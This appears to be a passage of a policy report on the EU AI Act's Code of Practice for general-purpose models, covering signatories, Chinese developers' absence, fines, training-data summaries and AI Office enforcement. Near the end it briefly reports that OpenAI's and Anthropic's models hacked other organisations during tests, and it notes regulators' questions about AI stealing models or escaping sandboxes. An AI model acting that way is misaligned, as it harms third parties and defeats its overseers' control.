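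Two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Kling AI, may have appointed an authorised representative under the AI Act. Prighter's *Authorised Representative for General Purpose AI Providers Under the EU AI Act*, a sales page, displays their logos among those of its customers. But Prighter also represents hundreds of companies under the GDPR and similar laws, so the logos do not show which service these two bought. Prighter charges large companies €4,752 a year for AI Act representation, so cost can hardly be stopping a company like Alibaba from appointing a representative.

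Mätzler, Prighter's founder, writes that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. He has a commercial interest in this reading, but it follows from the Act.

It is also unclear whether any of the seven has been in contact with the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in the autumn of 2026.

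Chinese officials do not seem to have made the Code a public issue. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed the new rules neutrally and included no Chinese reaction. Two weeks later, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Gao (2026) wrote for the business news service Yicai that the rules also reach providers outside the EU, but quoted no Chinese developer or official. These two reports are weak evidence of what Beijing thinks, but they suggest that the government was not campaigning against the law as Meta had done.

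### Why have Chinese developers not signed?

The companies have not given reasons, so outsiders have had to guess. The simplest explanation is that the companies earn very little in Europe. Christakis and Raj argue that DeepSeek could grow enormously elsewhere while treating Western markets as optional, and Zhipu's revenue figures fit this explanation. In the first half of 2025, 11.6 percent of Zhipu's revenue came from abroad, including 11.1 percent from Southeast Asia, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). About half a percent, or roughly $110,000, came from outside China and Southeast Asia.

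These percentages appear to cover only models installed on customers' own systems, so Zhipu may have earned more in Europe by selling access online. They also predate the 2026 rise in European demand. The explanation fits Alibaba less well, since it has a partner as large as Siemens.

Low revenue is a better reason to avoid expensive compliance work than to avoid signing. Dweve and Open Hippo signed without any known model, and a Chinese developer without a systemic-risk model could sign only the two short chapters. A company that sells little in Europe still faces a substantial risk, because the maximum fine is never below €15 million.

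Developers that release open-weight models may think signing is unnecessary, since those that qualify for the open-source exemption have little use for the Transparency chapter. The Copyright chapter would still be useful to them, because the exemption does not remove the copyright duty. Mistral and LINAGORA, which both release open models, signed the code.

Huxiu attributes Chinese companies' absence to pressure from both Beijing and the EU. A company that puts a trained model on a European cloud server for customers there may need a Chinese export licence and a security assessment for sending data abroad. China has also been considering limits on the export of its most advanced models. Huxiu suggests that signing the code and promoting open models in Europe could prompt Beijing to impose such limits, while holding back means higher compliance costs in the EU.

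Export rules could well discourage a company from expanding in Europe, but they are a weaker reason for not signing. Signing the Code does not export anything or require a developer to release weights, and many of these developers had already published their weights online. The Safety and Security chapter is a possible exception, since a Model Report might contain technical details that China would not want sent abroad. Huxiu does not make this argument, and it was writing about the content-marking code, which requires no such report.

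Reluctance to give information to a foreign regulator is a plausible motive for the same reason. DeepSeek's conduct in Italy and Berlin supports this explanation, though its conduct in South Korea counts against it. Not signing would only partly keep information from the regulator, which can still request documents directly from a company that avoids the Code's regular reports.

Chinese developers do not seem to object to safety promises as such. In January 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese companies' voluntary commitments on AI as similar to those of Western companies. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found no signatures from DeepSeek or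 Alibaba Cloud, or from the US companies Meta and xAI. These promises are less burdensome than the Code because none requires companies to send reports to the EU.

Chinese model developers also stayed off the content-marking code. The only Chinese company that Huxiu names among its signatories is Lenovo, which mainly makes computers. If Chinese developers had objected mainly to the demands of the July 2025 Code, some of them might have signed the content-marking code, as Meta did. It seems more likely that they see little benefit in signing any EU code. The main benefit is a regulator's goodwill, which matters less to a company with few European customers and no European office.

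### Are the large Chinese models systemic-risk models?

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a total that depends on the amount of training data as well as the size of the model. Huxiu equates this threshold with a model of about 70 billion parameters or more, and concludes that Chinese models of that size carry the full systemic-risk duties whether or not they are open. That conclusion does not follow, because size alone does not determine whether a model meets the threshold.

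By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens:

10^25 ÷ (6 × 70 billion) ≈ 24 trillion

With less data it stays below the threshold, and a smaller model trained on more data can exceed it.

Parameter counts are especially misleading for many Chinese models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek says its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them per token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold, even though the model is almost ten times the size that Huxiu gives. Newer models such as DeepSeek V4 may well have exceeded the threshold, but their size alone is not enough to tell.

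The Commission can also place a model that falls below the threshold in the category, as Huxiu notes. In 2025, DeepSeek's efficiency led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, but it remains at 10^25. So it is uncertain which Chinese developers, if any, need the Safety and Security chapter. For a developer that doesn't, not signing means forgoing help with the paperwork for only one or two articles.

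### Why does their absence matter more in 2026?

European companies have started to rely on Chinese models, partly because American ones no longer seem as dependable. In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, and Fable 5 briefly went offline around the world, according to Huxiu. The government later withdrew the controls, but European customers had seen that they could suddenly lose access to a foreign supplier's models. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not face this risk.

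Price is the other attraction. Huxiu also reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92 percent when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, notes that a large German technology company was reported in October 2026 to have dropped Mistral for Chinese open models. These individual cases don't show how common the practice is, but they include companies with plenty of choice.

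Some Chinese models reach Europeans through a signatory. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) says that Mistral offers Zhipu's GLM alongside its own models. Mistral's signature presumably does not cover GLM, because Zhipu developed the model and releases it under its own name. A customer could therefore choose a supplier that signed the Code and still get a model whose developer did not.

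Mendès France also tested how models available from European suppliers answer questions on topics sensitive in Beijing, such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and collected more than 4,400 answers. GLM refused or gave what he classed as propaganda 64 percent of the time in Chinese and 47 percent in English. The problem also appeared in a model from Mistral, a European developer that signed the code. Its Medium model denied the existence of camps in Xinjiang in 69 of 70 answers in Chinese, though never in French or English.

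*Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry companies may take on significant risks without realising it, including through open-source software that depends on Chinese AI. A developer that had signed the Transparency chapter would have promised these companies documentation, at least for models outside the open-source exemption. Without that promise, companies have to either rely on what the developer chooses to publish or test the model themselves.

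EU bodies have begun their own testing. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) is studying the capabilities, limitations and risks of Chinese open-weight models, along with those of leading American and European systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is also testing a couple of Chinese models. It already had access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The JRC and ENISA are also building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy, finance and health can try out AI tools on mock networks.

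Stanciuc reports that the JRC did not ask the Chinese developers for special access. It runs the models on its own secure computers. Open weights partly make up for a missing signature because the EU can examine the model without the developer's help, which it could not do with a closed model. But weights do not show where the training data came from or which incidents the developer knows about. The JRC's work also does not replace a safety review under the Act, since a Commission official said that safety and security were not its main focus.

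Europe may find it hard to avoid Chinese models. Huxiu quotes Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, who thinks that Chinese open models are more attractive to Europe than ever but that Europe cannot depend on them. If China restricts exports, European companies could keep the models they have already downloaded but might not get later ones.

### Which other developers are absent?

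Nvidia is probably the most important absent developer outside China after Meta. It is best known for chips but also makes AI models, which AIAL includes in its tracker, so a lack of models cannot explain its absence. Adobe and Midjourney are in the same position with their image models. None of the three is known to have refused the Code, and their reasons for not signing are unclear.

Apple's position is harder to determine. Its Apple Intelligence features, which run partly on models Apple built, reached iPhones in the EU in the spring of 2025. It is unclear whether Apple considers these to be general-purpose models under the Act. Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* lists Apple as a member of CCIA Europe, which criticized the Code. Apple's own position can't be inferred from that criticism, because Google and Amazon are also members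 and both signed.

The Commission's list also doesn't include any South Korean or Gulf developers, or Stability AI, the British company behind the Stable Diffusion image models. Stability AI, South Korea's LG and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, have all published weights that people in Europe can download. They may have duties under the Act, depending on their licences and on whether each model counts as general-purpose. For now, they fit best with the silent companies, though less certainly than DeepSeek does.

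Some absent developers have no obvious objection to EU rules. The Swiss AI Initiative, a public research project, developed its open Apertus model with the AI Act's transparency duties in mind. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs is part of a government that helps oversee the Act.

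## What do the rules promise signatories and ask of everyone else?

The Commission promises to supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they keep to the Code. A company that has not signed must report its own measures to the AI Office and explain why they are good enough, and it may face more questions. The duties in the AI Act and the maximum fines are the same for both.

Most of these rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

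### What do signatories gain?

The main benefit for signatories is narrower supervision. When a provider follows the Code, the Commission will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence" to it. For example, the AI Office can check whether Google has completed the Model Report that the Code requires, without first deciding whether some other document would satisfy Article 55.

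The AI Office can ask signatories fewer questions partly because they already give it much of the information it needs. Under Article 56 of the Act, the office must aim to have signatories report regularly on what they have done and what resulted, with lighter reporting for smaller companies. This wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Signatories to the safety chapter also send the office their Frameworks and Model Reports.

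A signatory may also receive a smaller fine if it breaks the law. Depending on the circumstances, the Commission "may take into account" commitments that a provider has implemented in line with the Code. A company that signed the Code and then neglected it would therefore have little to offer in mitigation. The position of a non-signatory that followed some of the Code's measures is less clear. It probably could not rely on this rule, because the rule refers to commitments and it has made none, but it could still point to its good conduct.

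The Commission can still investigate and fine a provider that has signed the code, and in the autumn of 2026 it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Companies that build products on a model can also file a complaint against its provider, whether or not the provider has signed.

The Code also covers only models, not the products built on them. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, a regulation that makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. When supervising these systems, the office can inspect the EU premises of any company, including signatories such as Google, order it to keep documents, and impose daily penalties if it does not cooperate.

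### What must non-signatories do?

The Commission can penalise a company for breaking the Act but not for refusing to sign the Code, because Articles 53 and 55 expressly allow companies to demonstrate compliance through alternative adequate means.

In its answers on signing, the European Commission writes that non-signatories "will have to report" their measures to the AI Office. This follows from the Act, because the Commission cannot assess a company's alternative means without knowing what they are. The Commission also expects these companies to explain how their measures ensure compliance. The Act does not mention this explanation, which is the Commission's own view of what a good demonstration contains.

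The Commission's only example of such an explanation is a gap analysis, which compares a provider's measures with those in the Code. Where they differ, the provider would explain why its own measures still satisfy the Act. The Code has 40 measures, five of them on copyright, according to EPRS. A provider that had signed no part of the Code might have to cover all 40 if it had a systemic-risk model. Without such a model, it would need to cover only the measures on transparency and copyright.

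Signatories commit to obeying robots.txt, but Meta, for example, has not named the protocols its web crawlers follow. A gap analysis would have to state whether they obey robots.txt and, if they don't, how Meta finds and respects opt-outs. A different method could be lawful, because Article 53 requires a policy for identifying opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", but does not mention robots.txt.

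A company does not have to write a gap analysis. The Commission mentions it only as one possibility, and its enforcement rules set no format or deadline for the explanation. A company could instead organise its explanation around the articles of the Act. The AI Office would probably still compare that explanation with the Code, since the Code is the method it has already accepted. Meta, which rejected the Code as an over-reach, may therefore have to respond to it point by point. But Meta can still leave out any measure it considers useless if it can persuade the AI Office that the law does not require it.

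Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models for evaluation. The Commission says this is because the AI Office will know less about how they comply and will typically need more detail. These requests can come at any time in a model's life and can cover every modification. For a company that updates its models as often as Meta did in 2026, answering them could take more work than the first report.

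Under Article 78 of the Act, authorities, including the Commission, may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must protect trade secrets. The AI Office therefore should not use extra requests to punish a company for refusing to sign. A non-signatory could probably reduce the number of requests it receives by volunteering detailed information early. The Commission expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively whether they follow the Code or comply by other means.

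### How do the rules apply to Google, xAI and Meta?

Google has signed all three chapters, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has signed none. The table assumes that each company has a systemic-risk model, which is likely but not officially confirmed.

| What the company must show | Google | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency: documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model | Documentation that follows the Code, which supplies a form | Its own documentation, with an explanation | Its own documentation, with an explanation |
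| Copyright: a policy for complying with EU copyright law | A policy that follows the Code's five measures | Its own policy, with an explanation | Its own policy, with an explanation |
| Safety and Security: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, cybersecurity | A Framework and Model Reports | A Framework and Model Reports | Its own methods, with an explanation |
| No chapter: public summary of training content | The AI Office's template | The AI Office's template | The AI Office's template |

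Whether a company signs the Code makes the least difference to transparency. Two annexes to the Act list what the documentation must contain at minimum, so a company that writes its own will end up with something close to the Code's form.

Signing the Code makes the most difference to safety obligations, which the Act states much more generally than the Code does. Google and xAI can follow the Code's procedure, while Meta has to design and defend its own. This gives Meta more freedom but less certainty about the result.

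xAI keeps a signatory's benefits for safety but not for transparency or copyright. The AI Office should already know a good deal about Grok's risks from xAI's Model Reports, and any extra requests would mainly concern documentation and copyright. By the same logic, xAI's safety commitments would probably do little to reduce a fine for a copyright failing, although the Commission has not addressed that case.

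### What was the first-year leniency?

The Commission promised that for one year from 2 August 2025 it would be patient with signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments. Its two documents describing this promise do not quite match.

In its answers on signing, the European Commission wrote that the AI Office "will not necessarily consider" late signatories "to have broken their commitments". This wording leaves room for exceptions and covers only the Code. The Commission went further in its general questions and answers on the Code, where it left out "necessarily" and added that the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act".

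The two documents also differ on when the leniency ends. The general answers limit it to the first year and say that from 2 August 2026 the Commission will use fines to enforce full compliance. The answers on signing give no end date, but they justify the leniency by the Code's recent publication, and the Code is no longer new. The leniency ended on 2 August 2026, so a company that signs today cannot count on it.

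The Commission could not fine any provider during that year, whether a signatory or not. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) calls this gap in enforcement a "grace period". The promise therefore gave signatories something extra only if the Commission would otherwise have used the year to build cases against them. MLex had reported that companies that refused to sign might face this, so the promise could still have influenced companies deciding whether to sign.

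The European Commission made no comparable promise to non-signatories, but it accepted in its guidelines that providers might need time to implement either the Code or their alternative measures. It invited any company that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office, and it offered particular consideration to companies about to release their first systemic-risk model. It also planned to take into account that outside firms that evaluate models were still developing their methods.

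One concession continues whether or not a provider has signed. Providers of older models, which have until August 2027 to comply, need not retrain those models or make them "unlearn" data where this is impossible for past training, or where retrieving the necessary information would be a disproportionate burden. They must, however, disclose and justify these gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

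### What does the Signatory Taskforce do?

Companies that have signed the Code regularly discuss how to apply it with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which first met on 30 January 2026. Membership is optional, and most signatories have joined, according to Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. It is unclear whether xAI is a member.

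The taskforce has influence but no decision-making power. Members may comment on guidance the AI Office is preparing, discuss new research and hear from outside experts. The AI Office can also use the meetings to tell members what it expects. Their comments do not replace the AI Office's public consultations, which are also open to non-signatories. Werner compares the arrangement to the permanent taskforce under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

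The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year, but it held four in less than six months. The fourth, on 17 July 2026, took place about two weeks before enforcement began. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the agenda, which included several points that a provider would want to know about early.

One was the "marginal-risk clause", which some companies include in their safety frameworks so that they can change their approach to safety if competitors release increasingly capable models that may be unsafe. The AI Office told members that they should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. Without those limits, a company in a competitive market could use the clause to justify almost any weakening of its safeguards.

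The meeting also covered web crawlers. Signatories are supposed to publish information about their crawlers and how these respect opt-outs, and to let rights holders receive automatic notifications when that information changes. If Meta doesn't offer notifications about changes to its crawler page, it would have to explain that kind of difference in any gap analysis.

Meta and other non-signatories lose early, detailed knowledge of how the AI Office interprets the Code and the chance to contest that interpretation before it is final. This matters to them because the AI Office also uses the Code as a benchmark for companies that have not signed. The loss is limited, however, because the AI Office has promised to publish high-level summaries of the meetings, subject to commercial confidentiality, and non-signatories can always approach it directly.

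### How large can a fine be?

The ceiling is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

3% × €500 million = €15 million

The ceiling is the fixed sum for companies with turnover below €500 million and the percentage for those above it. Pleias, a small French signatory, almost certainly falls below that threshold. The table's turnover figure for Pleias is an assumption, but any figure under €500 million would give the same ceiling. Meta's figure is a rounded estimate of its 2025 revenue.

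| Company | Annual turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | €5 million (assumed) | €150,000 | €15 million |
| A company at the crossover point | €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Meta | About $200 billion | About $6 billion | About $6 billion |

Meta's maximum fine is several times the €798 million the Commission fined it over Marketplace in 2024. Relative to size, the rule is harsher on small companies. The maximum would cost Meta about 11 days' revenue, but it would cost Pleias three years' turnover on the assumed figure. The Commission would be very unlikely to fine a small company that much, but the maximum gives small providers a stronger reason to want mitigation than their turnover alone would suggest.

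The AI Omnibus did not soften this rule, which falls under Article 101 and covers fines on providers of general-purpose models. It did cap fines on "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized, at the lower of the two amounts, but only for fines under Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act.

A signature does not change the ceiling either. It can only help a company to argue for a smaller fine beneath it.

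### Can the Commission still extend the Code to everyone?

The Commission can no longer give the Code general validity. Before the AI Omnibus, Article 56 allowed it to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding measure for applying an EU law, and "give it a general validity within the Union". The article did not specify how this would affect companies that had not signed. General validity might have put more pressure on them to follow the Code and made a refusal like Meta's much less useful. The Commission's guidelines still mention the power only because they predate the amendment.

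In the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the European Union explained that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and do not give a company a presumption of conformity, so approving one in this way was not strictly necessary. This makes the Code look less threatening than Meta suggested, but it also confirms that signatories have less legal protection than some may have hoped for.

The amendment did not weaken the Code for companies that have signed it. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although this form of approval no longer exists, but the preamble clarifies that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate. The AI Office and the AI Board used to make that assessment together. The Commission now makes it itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

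The Commission keeps a narrower power to set common rules for all providers. Article 56, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, still allows this if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The Commission and the Board have found the Code adequate, so the Commission could use this power only if that judgement changed.

Harmonised standards are more likely to change the position of non-signatories, because complying with them gives a developer a presumption of conformity, which signing the Code does not. Meta could follow a future standard without signing the Code, and would then have stronger legal protection than Google now has from signing. If the standards are late or unsatisfactory, the European Commission can adopt common specifications in their place.

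## Have signatories disclosed more than non-signatories?

Signatories have not clearly disclosed more in public than non-signatories. The large signatories publish training-data summaries that are about as informative as Meta's and xAI's. The best summaries come mostly from small developers, including both signatories and non-signatories. Signing may have had more effect on safety documents, but the best evidence for this comes from one company, xAI.

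### How good are the training-data summaries?

The summary of training content is the easiest document to compare, because every provider must publish one on the same template, as the European Commission's *EU Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out. By 2 December 2026, AIAL had found 80 summaries and given 64 of them separate grades, from A+ to F, for transparency and usefulness. Its method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), a peer-reviewed paper its researchers wrote with a colleague at the Mozilla Foundation. Roughly, a summary gets a low grade if it leaves out information or is too vague for people such as copyright holders to act on.

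The table compares the large signatories with xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers. The grades leave out summaries that AIAL has not yet assessed, including 12 of Microsoft's 20.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Summaries found | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Yes | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
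| Microsoft | Yes | 20 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | Yes | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | C to C+ | C | None listed |
| Meta | No | 3 | C | D+ | None listed |
| ByteDance | No | 4 | C | D to D+ | None listed |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | D+ | D+ | None listed |
| Tencent | No | 1 | C+ | C | None listed |

Meta has the same grades as most of Anthropic's models, and Tencent has the same grades as Google. DeepSeek does worse, but the tracker's only F went to a signatory, Microsoft, for its Phi-4 model.

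The two groups also look similar across the whole tracker. Six of the 15 signatories with a graded summary (40 percent) earned a B or better for transparency at least once, as did five of the 13 non-signatories (38 percent). The high scorers include the signatories Pleias and LINAGORA and two non-signatories, the Swiss AI Initiative and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most of the high scorers are small companies or public projects, and many release open models. A developer that already publishes its models and describes its data loses little by filling in the template properly, so openness probably explains these grades better than signing does.

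*EU AI Act training transparency* points out that nobody audits the answers, so a good grade does not prove that they are true. The template also requires companies to state which kinds of sources they used, but not how much data came from each. A company that trained almost entirely on licensed data would tick the same box as one that used a single licensed dataset. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that such disclosures also leave out the practices and standards behind a dataset, and the reasons for them.

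The summaries indicate that two Chinese developers, ByteDance and Tencent, have general-purpose models on the EU market, which had been uncertain. The companies would have little reason to publish the summaries otherwise.

### Which models have no summary?

AIAL lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one. All 46 come from companies that signed the Code. Google has 14, Anthropic has six, and Black Forest Labs, IBM and OpenAI have four each.

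The pattern probably reflects which developers AIAL has checked, rather than lower compliance among signatories. Alibaba, Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu are not in its tracker, although Europeans use or can download models from all four. AIAL also lists nothing as missing from xAI, but it has no summary for Grok 4.6. If it had checked every non-signatory as closely as it checked Google, the list would almost certainly be longer and less one-sided.

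Some of the 46 models may not need their own summary. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) discusses OpenAI, which published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, one summary could cover both, unless they differ enough to count as separate models. A simple count also disadvantages companies that release many models, such as Google.

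The list does show that a signature is no guarantee of a summary, since AIAL found none at all from four signatories, including IBM.

### Who published thin summaries?

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (26 August 2026) reported that many developers had given little or no information about their training data. It did not accuse any company by name. It mentioned Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI only because they had not immediately answered when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. All of these except Meta had signed the Code.

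The AI Accountability Lab did name companies. By 7 August it had found 39 summaries and graded 38. These averaged about a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations".

| Problem the lab described | Companies it named | Signed the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| The summary is hard to find | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | Yes |
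| One document covers a whole family of different models | Google | Yes |
| The summary does not name the company's web crawlers | Mistral | Yes |
| The wording leaves unclear what the company actually did | Anthropic, Microsoft | Yes |
| The section on illegal content does not mention removing child sexual abuse material | xAI | Safety chapter only |
| The lab found no summary at all | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi | No |

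Signatories make up most of the table, partly because they had published more for the lab to criticise. Meta is not in the table, but its summaries have similar faults.

Nearly all providers shared other faults. The lab found no provider that had named the websites it crawled, although xAI named one, X, five days later. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. The archive changes over time, so outsiders can't tell which pages a model may have learned from.

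The lab also gave some credit to the signatories Anthropic and Mistral for publishing separate summaries for models in the same family. These summaries often reveal important technical and legal differences.

### Did signatories publish sooner?

The largest signatories were late to publish summaries of their training data. The duty to do so took effect in August 2025, but seven months later Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, had only five summaries to review. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, and the one for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published any.

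The same month, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) found summaries from only four providers, all for small or open-source models. So some of the best early examples came from developers that had never signed the code, while two of the most prominent signatories had published none.

Blankvoort and colleagues thought this called into question whether some large developers would keep their commitments under the Code. Their worry is reasonable, but a signatory that had not published a summary was failing to follow the Act rather than breaking a commitment in the Code.

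Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that companies may have delayed deliberately, each waiting for another to publish the first full summary while the AI Office could not yet enforce the rule. It also suggests that they may have been reluctant to admit that they all train on essentially the same public data.

Later events fit the first explanation well. Known summaries rose from 39 in the first week of enforcement to 80 four months later. In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had also published theirs.

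Some of this growth comes from new models. Microsoft, a signatory, has also been publishing summaries for old Phi models, which the law does not require until August 2027. But companies in both groups published mainly when enforcement was close or had already begun, so the prospect of fines seems to have had more effect than the Code.

### Can outsiders check the copyright promises?

Copyright policies are hard to compare, since even signatories may keep theirs private. Web crawlers are a better test, because the Code asks for public information about them that the Act does not mention. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) notes that signatories to the Copyright chapter promise to tell rights holders which crawlers they use. Mistral made that commitment, but the AI Accountability Lab found that the company had not identified its crawlers in its training summary.

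Mistral may publish the names elsewhere, so this does not prove that it broke its promise. But a photographer who read only the summary would not know which crawler to block. Meta made no such promise, yet it has a page for web developers about its crawlers, so here too the signatory has not clearly disclosed more than the non-signatory.

### Do signatories publish more about safety?

Signatories publish somewhat clearer accounts of how their safety work fits the EU's rules. OpenAI and xAI refer to the Code in their published frameworks, while Meta has not explained how its safety work on Muse Spark satisfies Article 55. ByteDance and DeepSeek do not appear to have explained how their work satisfies it, though it is uncertain whether either company has a systemic-risk model.

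xAI is the most useful case because its frameworks from before and after it adopted the Code's four compulsory risks can be compared. Its earlier rewrite for Californian law had not widened the list of risks, so the Code is the likelier cause of the change. The effect on substance was smaller, as the missing section on manipulation shows.

It is much harder to say whose framework is better. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still partly define compliance and safety by their own criteria, which makes the developers difficult to compare. A developer decides what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and it does not have to disclose these as decisions. OpenAI, for example, thinks monitoring after release may be the better way to deal with manipulation. Another company could reasonably rely on tests before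 release, and counting published pages or thresholds would not show which approach is safer.

Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies how to make them. The European Commission's October 2026 report on who is responsible for risk inside a company includes a detailed checklist that outsiders could use to compare frameworks, but only on that subject.

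Even a clear framework may not describe what a company does. In November 2026, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders, saying that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results, as Uuk reports. This weakness affects signatories as much as Meta, because the Code calls for more detailed reports but does not ensure that they are accurate.

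### Would signatories have disclosed as much without the Code?

Some signatories would probably have disclosed information without the Code. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety policies in 2023, two years before the Code existed. Companies already used to disclosure had less to lose by signing, so greater disclosure by signatories would not prove that the Code caused it.

The Code could also have had a large effect that the public cannot see, because signatories send much of what they write under it to the AI Office. Google may have told the AI Office far more about Gemini than Meta has about Muse Spark, even though their public training summaries are about equally informative.

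Training summaries are a poor measure of whether signing the Code leads to more disclosure, because the Act requires them from signatories and non-signatories alike. The AI Office can compare the two groups much better, since it receives signatories' reports and can demand equivalent information from non-signatories. It does not seem to have published such a comparison.

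## How has the AI Office treated the two groups since August 2026?

The AI Office has sent formal questions to both signatories and non-signatories. The only recipients publicly known by name are OpenAI and Anthropic, two signatories whose models had hacked other organisations during tests. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies. As of 6 December, no fine, formal proceeding or compulsory model evaluation under the rules for general-purpose models was publicly known.

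| Date (2026) | Event | Companies known to be involved |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July | Officials confirm that two developers have told the Commission about hacking incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 2 August | The Commission gains its enforcement powers | All providers |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | More than 30, unnamed |
| By 9 October | The Commission asks for information about the incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
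| 12 October | The Commission publishes draft procedural rules | None named |
| November | News of further questions about the incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports preparations for formal investigations | OpenAI, Anthropic |

### What did the AI Office ask in August?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, about three weeks after the powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents some providers, reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week.

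The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, and especially how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. On 9 October, Virkkunen said the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

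These subjects are closer to the Code than to the Act itself. Article 55 names cybersecurity but not outside evaluators or monitoring after release, which the Code's Safety and Security chapter covers. If Meta received the same questions, it had to answer some about subjects taken from the Code, which it had refused to sign.

The copyright questions went to many more companies. Euractiv reported that over 30 had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same figure for all the requests, which went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Both reports could be right if every recipient got the copyright questions and only some got the safety questions too, which would also fit Mätzler's account.

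Companies are legally required to answer the Commission's requests. If a company ignores one, the Commission can send a second and then fine the company if it still doesn't respond, according to Euractiv.

### Who received the requests?

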